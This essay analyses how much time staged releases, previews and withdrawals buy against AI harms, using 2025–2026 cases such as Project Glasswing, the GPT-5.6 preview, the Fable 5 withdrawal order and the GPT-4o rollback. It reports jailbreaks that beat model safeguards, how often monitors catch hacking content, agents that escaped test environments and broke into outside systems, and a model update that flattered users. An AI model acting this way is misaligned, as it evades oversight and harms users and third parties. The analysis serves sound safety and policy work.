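The latency period of a harm is the time from its cause to its visible damage. A long latency period gives people more time to stop the harm if they watch what a system can do or how it behaves. If they wait for the damage, the latency period becomes part of the detection lag.

Suppose a hosted coding assistant writes software with a hidden weakness for a city's waterworks. Intruders take 23 months to find the weakness and get into the controls, and they shut off the water a month later. Replacing the software does not remove intruders already inside, so the harm lag is 23 months and the latency period is 24 months. The company behind the assistant needs one month to decide and two months to withdraw the assistant and replace the software.

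If the company inspects the assistant's code and finds the weakness in month 3, it finishes in month 6, with 17 months to spare. If it waits until something goes wrong, it learns of the weakness in month 24 and finishes in month 27, four months too late. The last column shows what happens if the intruders are faster and shut off the water after six months.

| What alerts the company | Water off after 24 months | Water off after 6 months |
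|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the code in month 3 | 17 months early | 1 month late |
| Loss of the water supply | 4 months late | 4 months late |

The extra 18 months of latency give the company that inspects its code 18 more months to act, but they don't help the company that waits for damage to appear. A stop that begins then is too late to prevent that damage whatever the numbers are, because the point of no return for a harm cannot come after the harm itself.

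A long latency can even make waiting worse. If the assistant writes the same weakness into the software of ten more cities each month, the company stops it after 90 cities when the water fails in month 6, but after 270 when it fails in month 24. Some drugs and chemicals did damage in a similar way, because people kept using them until the harm showed.

Waiting for damage can work if a smaller harm comes first. If intruders shut off a village's water in month 8 and investigators traced the cause at once, the company would finish in month 11, a year before the point of no return for the city. People who expect a warning shot are relying on a small harm like this one arriving early enough, and on somebody recognising what caused it. Moore and colleagues noted that a worm like Slammer could have stopped spreading after ten minutes and lain dormant. People would then probably have taken hours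 or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

The company that inspects its code gets an earlier warning, but it has to put up with false alarms. It also has to persuade people to give up a useful product that has not hurt anyone, which is much harder than persuading them after damage has occurred.

### The argument that adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the best case I know of that society will have time to respond. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Inventions may come quickly, but organisations have to change how they work before a technology transforms anything, and that tends to take decades. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their factories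 around it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill people, because of regulation and because organisations want evidence that a system is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect society to have time to notice problems and adapt, and they would rather use that time to make society resilient than to restrict AI.

Recent figures partly support them. According to Census Bureau data in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), only a quarter of American businesses use AI, although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. Individuals have adopted AI much faster. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million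 in 2023. Still, trying a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising a hospital around one, and the pace of workplace adoption seems closer to that of electricity than to that of the Slammer worm.

The argument is strongest for harms that require many organisations to hand over their work to AI, such as gradual disempowerment or accidents in hospitals and power grids. It is much weaker for a thief who steals a model's weights or an attacker who needs one good answer, since neither depends on anyone else adopting AI. It also does not cover developers, who can use a new model before anyone outside has heard of it. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider misuse, and propose strengthening defences outside the model, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws.

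But people adopt defences slowly too. The Slammer worm spread through machines whose owners had not installed a patch released six months earlier, and organisations still take a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Slow adoption lengthens the harm lag for dependence on AI, but it reduces the time that better defences can add to the harm lag for attacks.

National averages may also hide the places that matter most. An economy in which 16% of employees use AI daily could contain a tax office that is already in year eight. For harm from dependence, the better evidence is how long a particular hospital, bank or ministry could keep working if its AI stopped, and whether it has ever tested this.

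## Working out how much time a staged release buys

A developer has little control over how fast criminals work or how fast organisations adopt AI, but it can choose how quickly people get a new model. Developers often describe staged release as a way to gain time, and it can be when it delays the danger more than the response. A stage that delays both by the same number of days doesn't make anyone safer.

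### What a stage does to each time

A staged release can lengthen the harm lag, because fewer people can use the model to cause harm and because defenders with early access can repair weaknesses before attackers have the model. It can shorten the detection lag if a fault appears during the first weeks of limited use. The company can also decide on a withdrawal and carry it out more easily with twenty customers than with a hundred million, because it can phone each of them.

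Suppose fraudsters could misuse a hosted model, and a certain amount of fraud becomes unavoidable 30 days after public release. The company would notice the fraud 25 days after release and need ten more days to decide and act, so it would withdraw the model five days too late. It is considering a 20-day preview before the public release. The table counts days from when anyone outside the company first gets access to the model.

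| What happens | Harm unavoidable | Stop complete | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preview | Day 30 | Day 35 | 5 days late |
| Preview in which nobody learns or fixes anything | Day 50 | Day 55 | 5 days late |
| Preview in which banks improve their defences, slowing the harm by ten days | Day 60 | Day 55 | 5 days early |
| Preview users run into the fault on day 12 | Day 50 | Day 22 | 28 days early |

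In the second row, the preview postpones everything by 20 days and changes nothing else. The useful time a stage buys is

**increase in harm lag + decrease in stopping time,**

with both counted from the public release. The length of the stage does not appear in the formula. It matters only because people need time to find and fix things.

### What a clean preview can rule out

Suppose a preview ends without one serious failure. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). That chance drops to 5% when pn reaches ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. With 95% confidence, then, the failure rate is below about

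**3/n.**

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a preview of one million sessions without a failure is consistent with a rate of up to 3 failures per million, or 3,000 a day once the public runs a billion sessions a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the company cannot tell from the preview. To lower the bound to one failure a day, it would need three billion clean sessions, which is three days of full public use.

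Real previews usually support a weaker bound than 3/n. If the company notices only 30% of failures, the bound rises to about 10/n, or 10,000 a day in the example. Sessions are also rarely independent. If the million sessions come from 2,000 engineers, and the failure depends on who is using the model and what for, n is closer to 2,000. The bound is then 0.15% of users, or 150,000 people out of a hundred million. If the developer changes the model or its safeguards halfway through, it has to restart the count, because the earlier sessions are weak evidence about the new version.

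Rare faults also take longer to appear in a small preview. At 100,000 sessions a day, a fault that occurs once in a million sessions takes ten days on average to appear. At a billion sessions a day, it appears after about 90 seconds on average and recurs about a thousand times a day. This is a fair argument for releasing quickly and fixing faults as they appear if the faults are minor, but a poor one if a single failure could be a catastrophe.

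Developers can find some common faults without a preview. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with the previous model and had Sol write a new final reply to each. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a forecast from this method that about 8.6 replies per 100,000 would break OpenAI's harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method on the previous model, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer problems. The method cannot show what users will try once they have a more capable model.

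### Attackers are missing from the sample

The rule of three assumes that preview users behave like later users. A preview for trusted organisations breaks this assumption for deliberate misuse.

Suppose that after public release, one session in 100,000 comes from somebody seriously trying to misuse the model, and the safeguards fail in a tenth of those. That is one failure per million sessions, or a thousand a day at a billion sessions a day. A preview among vetted companies might contain no such attempts. In that case n, the number of attacks observed, is zero however many sessions the preview runs, and 3/n gives no upper bound on how often the safeguards fail under attack.

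Attackers also learn from each other. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Once somebody publishes one that works, the failure rate can jump overnight, so an estimate that was correct last week may be useless.

Trusted users are much better for finding accidents, and for checking whether the safeguards obstruct honest work, than for learning about attackers. For that, a developer has to hire people to try to attack the model, even though they are few and do not share a criminal's motives.

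### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Between stages, outside research groups, including one at Cornell University, studied the larger versions.

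The researchers found that people considered the model's writing fairly convincing and that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. Software could recognise its output about 95% of the time, which OpenAI did not consider good enough on its own. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse. There was little to fix in the model, so the staged release mainly produced knowledge and a tool for detecting the model's text.

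OpenAI had less control during the nine months than it might seem. Because it was publishing weights, it could not have taken back the May version if somebody had found a serious danger in June. Two recent graduates also published their own copy of the full model in August, more than two months before OpenAI did. Little harm followed even the full release, so GPT-2 is weak evidence about whether staging works when a model is dangerous.

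### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, 2026

Claude Mythos Preview was a better test because it could find and exploit software flaws that mattered. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Soon afterwards, a Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 temporarily.

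Defenders therefore had a head start of 63 days, or somewhat longer for flaws that Anthropic had found before April. The last public count before the general release is from 22 May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had by then found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 flaws of that severity in open-source software, and maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%.

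The figures for flaws of all severities are lower. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the same dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) has kept updating.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
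| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

So maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws shortly before comparable models became widely available. Even at the average pace of the following months, they would have patched only about 150 by 9 June. Between the two dates in the table, they patched about three flaws a day, while Anthropic reported 21 a day and its models found 91.

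The model found flaws quickly, but people had to do most of the work that followed. Somebody has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a report, design a patch and get users to install it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October its reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch serious flaws, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

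A rough calculation suggests that the 63-day head start was too short even for the quickest cases. If Anthropic reported a flaw on 7 April, an average patch would have been ready on 21 April. At the 87-day median for patching flaws under attack, a typical organisation would have installed the patch around 17 July, more than five weeks after Fable 5 came out. Anthropic's usual 90-day deadline for publishing a flaw was also longer than the head start.

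The head start did more for companies that could fix their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Corporate customers using a different Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, but they used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, so those patches can't be credited to the restriction on Mythos.

Outsiders disagree about how well the project has gone. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of fixes at only 217, counting entries in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings rather than using the dashboard's total. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, thinks part of this criticism misreads Anthropic's figures. He also notes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software without the fixes appearing in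 the public count. By either count, most of the reported open-source flaws were still open in November.

VulnCheck argues more convincingly that the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic suggested. It has tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. That is reassuring about those 442, but it doesn't cover the thousands of findings that are still unpublished.

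Anthropic could not have extended the head start indefinitely, because other developers were catching up. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls Sol "competitive with Mythos Preview" on one test of exploiting flaws. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, 93 days after Glasswing began, and open-weight models were following some months behind. Even if Anthropic had held its own model back for a year, defenders would have had only about three months before attackers could try a similar one.

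Other people are also finding the same flaws, so a head start of months now looks optimistic. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) counted two findings that Anthropic had marked as duplicates. By November there were more than 1,600. Some of the increase may come from Anthropic updating the ledger in occasional batches, but the company sees the same trend. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that the 90-day deadline will fall to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, because when one model can find a flaw, it is increasingly likely that another model will find it too.

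Glasswing probably gave useful time to the owners of browsers, cloud services and other software who can fix flaws and push out updates themselves. For much open-source software, it mostly postponed the exposure. Anthropic also used the nine weeks to build safeguards. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such models. It released such a model 18 days later. If the new safeguards worked well, they may have protected the unpatched software better than the patching effort did.

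### GPT-5.6, June and July 2026

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to approved partners because of its hacking ability, the first such request to an American company before a launch. The preview began on 26 June with around 20 organisations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*), which OpenAI did not name. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined the model. The restriction ended on 7 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*.

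The preview lasted 13 days. If the organisations ran a combined 100,000 sessions a day, which is a guess, that makes 1.3 million sessions. Even if all of them were clean, the rule of three would still allow for up to 2,300 failures a day at a billion daily sessions. Not all of the preview sessions would count as evidence anyway, because OpenAI kept changing the system. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*.

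OpenAI published safety reports at the start and end of the preview, and comparing them shows part of what changed. The first, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), describes a large automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests. The best one found succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, all before the preview began. The July report adds results from four private external testing organisations, which had been attacking the safeguards since 3 June. OpenAI dealt with everything they found before the public launch.

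The British government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and writing programs to exploit them. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak, but the institute expected further testing to turn up more. OpenAI argues that its safeguards make a serious attack very difficult because the attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model and faces a barrier at each. The institute's findings weaken this argument, since an attacker with a universal jailbreak does not have to beat each barrier separately.

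In OpenAI's defence, the institute's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and see at once whether it had flagged them. No criminal can do that, so an ordinary attacker would need longer. But anyone estimating the harm lag for GPT-5.6 should assume that somebody will eventually get past the safeguards, and count the time until then in days or weeks. One of OpenAI's own measures also hardly changed. On a set of difficult test cases, its monitoring system caught 81.6% of the hacking material in the June report and 80.6% in July.

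OpenAI said it wanted to learn from the preview customers whether legitimate users could still do normal work with the safeguards on, and trusted organisations are the right people to ask. The evidence about attackers came from hired testers and government institutes, who could have done the same work without any preview customers. The 13 days were useful mainly because they gave the testers and institutes more time to test and OpenAI more time to respond.

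Outsiders could not tell what result would have kept GPT-5.6 in preview. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained of an informal licensing system with "no consistent rules". Case-by-case decisions can be quick, as this one was, but without a stated test it is hard to know whether the model was released because it passed or because people lost patience.

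### Staging use inside the company

A limited release to customers doesn't restrict how the developer uses its own models. On 9 July, the day GPT-5.6 went on general release, agents from OpenAI's internal hacking tests got into a Modal customer's application. They reached Hugging Face two days later.

Anthropic is also trying to stage internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This research makes AI more capable, so it could shorten many of the other times.

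Fourteen days without a serious failure would be weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, it is consistent with a rate as high as 3/14 per day, or about one serious failure every five days. This estimate also assumes that staff use the model as heavily during the wait as afterwards, but the wait is meant to hold back one important use. In the Hugging Face case, a 14-day wait would just have covered OpenAI's detection lag if the lag is counted from 8 July (11.5 days), but not if it is counted from May (54 days).

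The wait delays progress only slightly, though, because time horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days at the current doubling time. Two weeks could prevent a bad mistake if Anthropic tests the model intensively during that time and extends the wait when something looks wrong. Otherwise, staff will start the same research with the same model two weeks later, and thieves will have had the same chance to steal the weights.

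### Telling useful time from postponement

The best measure of a head start is how many weaknesses defenders have fixed on the computers people actually use by the time access widens. This is much more informative than how many they have found. A growing list of unpatched flaws means that the model's next users could exploit them, though it doesn't mean that software has become less safe, since the flaws were there all along. If fixing takes four months and the stage lasts two, either the stage has to be longer or the defenders need more people. Anthropic seems to have drawn the second conclusion. When it expanded Glasswing, it said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them and getting the patches installed.

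A longer stage helps only while comparable models stay out of attackers' hands. With Mythos, a competitor limited that time to about three months. A developer that is only a few weeks ahead can't give defenders more than a few weeks by itself. Rivals could give them longer by agreeing to wait together, or a government could require the wait, as Washington more or less did in June.

How much a stage helps detection depends on who used the model, how often, and whether anyone seriously tried to misuse it. Before the stage begins, the developer should also be able to name a finding that would extend it. If no result could change the date of general release, the stage only postpones release, even if the testing is good. In the earlier example, finding the fault on day 12 of the preview gains the company 33 days, taking it from 5 days late to 28 days early, but only because it then acts on what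 it found.

The developer must also still be able to withdraw the model. OpenAI could have cut off GPT-5.6's preview customers, but it could not have withdrawn GPT-2. Withdrawal gets harder with every stage as customers build the model into their own products, so before widening access, a developer should try a withdrawal at the current stage and find out how long it takes.

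## Estimating how quickly a hosted model can be withdrawn

A developer that hosts its own model can stop answering requests at any time, but someone must have the authority to order this, and engineers must cut off the developer's own customers. Cloud companies that resell the model must cut off theirs too, and businesses that built products on it need a substitute. Withdrawing the model does not undo what people have already done with it.

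*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early plan for restricting or withdrawing a model, based on how companies handle computer break-ins. It lists five things a developer can do: block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid some uses, or shut the model down. It recommends that developers decide in advance what would trigger each step and who may order it. It also recommends that contracts allow for interruptions and that customers such as emergency services have a fallback. In one of its scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at night, and the head of the security team shuts it down without waking the chief executive, because the plan allows it.

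Later work has extended this plan but not replaced it. *Beyond Training* (2026) says a hosting company should document four procedures: slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a version with notice, and closing the whole platform in a catastrophe. *AI Debris* (2026) adds that somebody should be formally responsible for the risks that remain after a withdrawal. Much of this is still only advice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists response playbooks among the measures organisations could develop, and ranks them third for cost-effectiveness.

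### Authority inside the company

*The Law of Stop* explains that after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California tightened its legal rules on who may stop a process at an oil refinery. Any employee may now recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the operator in charge of the unit may order one.

AI developers tend to be vaguer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment as a usual part of a developer's safety policy. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for naming removal from the market as a last resort without explaining what would trigger it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is much more precise, but it covers the company's own agents, which can be paused without cutting off paying customers.

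### The order to withdraw Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government ordered a withdrawal for the first time. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

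*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At about 1 pm the next day, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued instead that the technique was simple and that other companies' models could do the same things.

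At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everybody. When Amodei phoned him about this, Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

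The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks early that Friday, while a source at Anthropic says the 1 pm call included no details of the threat. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details either. By either account, the government issued a binding order about a day after Jassy's warning.

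Part of the reason is that Commerce needed nobody else's consent. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing that this kind of letter, unlike a licence, does not need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when an export might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce has often used similar letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

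The weak point in the government's case was its claim that answering a foreigner's prompt amounts to exporting the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the bureau had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over such access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also considers the argument a stretch, because users never see the model's weights or code. The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could collect enough answers to train its own model, a danger Anthropic itself has often warned about.

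A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later. If Anthropic had gone to court instead of complying, a judge might have suspended the order. The government acted quickly partly because it used a power of doubtful legality and Anthropic chose to comply.

### Who else could order a withdrawal

Commerce could do the same again. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to reimpose the licence requirement, without any stated criteria or right of appeal. The other federal route, an executive order of 2 June 2026, is voluntary. It invites developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly disclaims compulsory licensing. American courts can also order a company to stop doing something, within days in an emergency, but somebody has to sue first. California did not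 sue OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face until November.

The European Union has a clearer power but a slower procedure. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before acting, the Commission normally has to give the developer at least ten working days to respond, though it can skip this step in an emergency. An ordinary case would therefore take at least about two weeks, or longer if the model is evaluated first.

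National regulators in Europe can sometimes move faster under other laws. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority issued an emergency order over ChatGPT's handling of personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day.

The Commission has been much slower to respond to the agents that escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. By mid-October, according to The Next Web, it had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month. An investigation may not lead to a withdrawal, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

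### From the order to the switch-off

Public notices make it possible to time the Fable 5 withdrawal fairly closely. The table uses copies of the notices from Anthropic (IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026)), Amazon's cloud business AWS (Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026)) and Netlify, which passes its customers' requests on to AI models (Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026)).

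| Washington time | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, about 1 pm | Officials demand by phone that Anthropic take the models down | About 4 h 20 min before |
| 5:21 pm | Lutnick's letter arrives | 0 |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts notice of the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions | 4 h 5 min |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access | About 4 h 40 min |
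| 13 June, 4:25 am | Netlify tells customers that requests to Fable 5 are failing | 11 h 4 min |

The rollback lag was therefore about 4 hours 40 minutes from the letter, or nine hours from the phone call. Anthropic spent some of that time arguing with officials, so the engineering alone probably took less.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 is good evidence that a willing company can cut off a model in a single evening, even one that Anthropic described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Older cases took longer, but their times are counted from release and so include the time it took to notice a problem. O'Brien and colleagues give 16 hours for Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that turned abusive, and three days for Galactica, a Meta model that made things up. Counted from release, Fable 5 took a little over three days.

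But almost everything favoured a quick withdrawal. The model was three days old, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8, was still available, and the company obeyed the order. The order also left the weights on Anthropic's computers and did not stop its American employees from using them, so it would have done little about a model that was dangerous inside the company.

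The model also did not resist. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) warns that ordinary containment works only if an AI system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach and control. Otherwise, according to the paper, they may have to shut down critical infrastructure across a wide area, which would probably be catastrophic in itself.

The withdrawal probably did not prevent much harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from these findings, but anyone with access to the other models could check them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If the jailbreak had been dangerous, attackers would have had three days to use it before the withdrawal.

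### Partners and resellers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to Fable 5 through their clouds, so Anthropic had to ask at least one other company to act. AWS posted its notice 36 minutes after Anthropic's. Netlify posted its notice more than six hours after users had lost access, but the delay was harmless because the requests it passed on were already failing. The delay would have mattered if Netlify had run the model on its own computers.

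For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require any partner that holds the weights to withdraw the model when the developer decides to. They also see an advantage in partners, since a cloud company could shut down a model if its developer could not or would not.

Some businesses may not know that they use a model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for software that calls the model under another name or switches to it automatically, and for suppliers that might still be sending requests to it.

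A withdrawal is complete only when the slowest partner has finished. If ten partners run the model, and each independently has a 90% chance of switching it off within six hours, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To raise that to 95%, each partner would need a 99.5% chance. A developer could avoid relying on ten companies by designing the partners' copies to stop unless the developer renews their permission every few hours.

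### What ended the suspension

Restoring access to the models took far longer than withdrawing them. By Sunday 14 June, senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington. The company trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. According to a US official quoted by Axios, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged the first changes inadequate, and the heads of several agencies had to approve the final ones.

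On 26 June, Commerce let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, though customers of the big cloud providers had to wait longer. The new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity.

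The controls lasted 18 days, roughly 90 times as long as the switch-off. An official who orders a withdrawal on weak evidence therefore risks weeks of disruption if the alarm is false, which is a good reason to hesitate. A stated test for restoring the model would lower that risk. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for such a test and asked who would decide, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

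### Customers who depend on the model

Businesses that had already adopted Fable 5 had little protection. Spencer Fane points out that many contracts offer credits for short outages and a right to cancel after very long ones, but 18 days falls between the two. For Anthropic, the largest loss may have come from investors' doubts. The forecaster FutureSearch put the company's bad-case value after 90 days at about $627 billion while the ban lasted and about $720 billion once it ended. These are one forecaster's estimates, but they give some idea of why a company would resist an order.

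On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Some expert testers had felt beforehand that something was slightly off, but the formal tests looked good. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Hardly anyone objected, since users had been content with that version a week earlier. Withdrawing a model that people have used for longer can be much harder, as OpenAI later found with GPT-4o itself.

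On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Many users objected, some because they had built their work around the model and others because they missed its warm manner and wrote about it as a friend. Within about a day, Altman agreed to bring it back. Paying customers soon had access again, with a promise of plenty of notice before any future removal. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

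| Withdrawal | Time in use beforehand | Time from order or decision to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 days | Under 5 hours |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 3 days | About 24 hours |
| GPT-4o itself, August 2025 | Almost 15 months | Reversed within days, completed after 190 days |

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, not because it had found a danger. If it had given a safety reason, users might have accepted the removal, and OpenAI could have refused to restore the model. But it would still have had to convince people who liked the model and had seen nothing wrong with it. O'Brien and colleagues predicted this in 2023, when they noted that Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw because hardly anything depended on them yet.

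Their remedy is to prepare fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. A developer can also exempt critical customers for a while. In another of their scenarios, the company considers this but decides against it because attackers could break into the exempt customers' accounts and continue from there. An exemption also lengthens the rollback lag for any harm those customers could cause.

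### Effects already in the world

Repairing damage can take much longer than switching off its cause. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent a faulty update to Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and replaced it 78 minutes later. The replacement spared computers that had not yet downloaded the faulty file, but by Microsoft's estimate, 8.5 million had already crashed. Many could not start properly to download the correction, so somebody had to go to each one and delete the file by hand. Six days later, about 97% of the Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software were back online. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

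The time needed for this kind of repair depends on how many people can do it:

**repair time = number of repairs × time per repair ÷ number of workers.**

A company with 10,000 broken machines and 50 technicians would need 50 hours, or more than six working days, to fix them all if each repair takes 15 minutes. Withdrawing the update an hour earlier would help only by reducing the number of machines that broke.

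Similar work can remain after a hosted model is withdrawn. If a coding assistant has been writing insecure software, its developer can withdraw it in an evening, but customers still have to find and replace the code. They can do that only if somebody knows where the code went. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customers' Fable 5 data, which lets it look back at what people did with the model. Withdrawing the model must not destroy such records. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) makes preserving evidence the first priority for the first six hours.

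But a company may be reluctant to keep a record of its own failure. *AI Debris* recommends freezing the records and holding a review after each withdrawal, but warns that only the organisations with the least to hide would do this without some legal protection.

### Turning the cases into an estimate

Five hours is a reasonable estimate of the rollback lag for a new hosted model if the company complies. For an established model, the estimate should include the chance that somebody resists. Suppose a regulator orders the withdrawal of a model that hospitals and banks have used for two years, and there is a 70% chance that the company switches it off in five hours, a 20% chance that critical customers win a ten-day exemption, and a 10% chance that the company goes to court and keeps the model running for 60 days.

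The typical time is still five hours, but the mean is about eight days, and the court case accounts for three quarters of that. If the harm becomes unavoidable one day after the order, the withdrawal has a 70% chance of being in time. If it becomes unavoidable two weeks after the order, the chance is 90%. Faster engineering would barely change these figures, but deciding in advance who gets an exemption, and for how long, could change them considerably.

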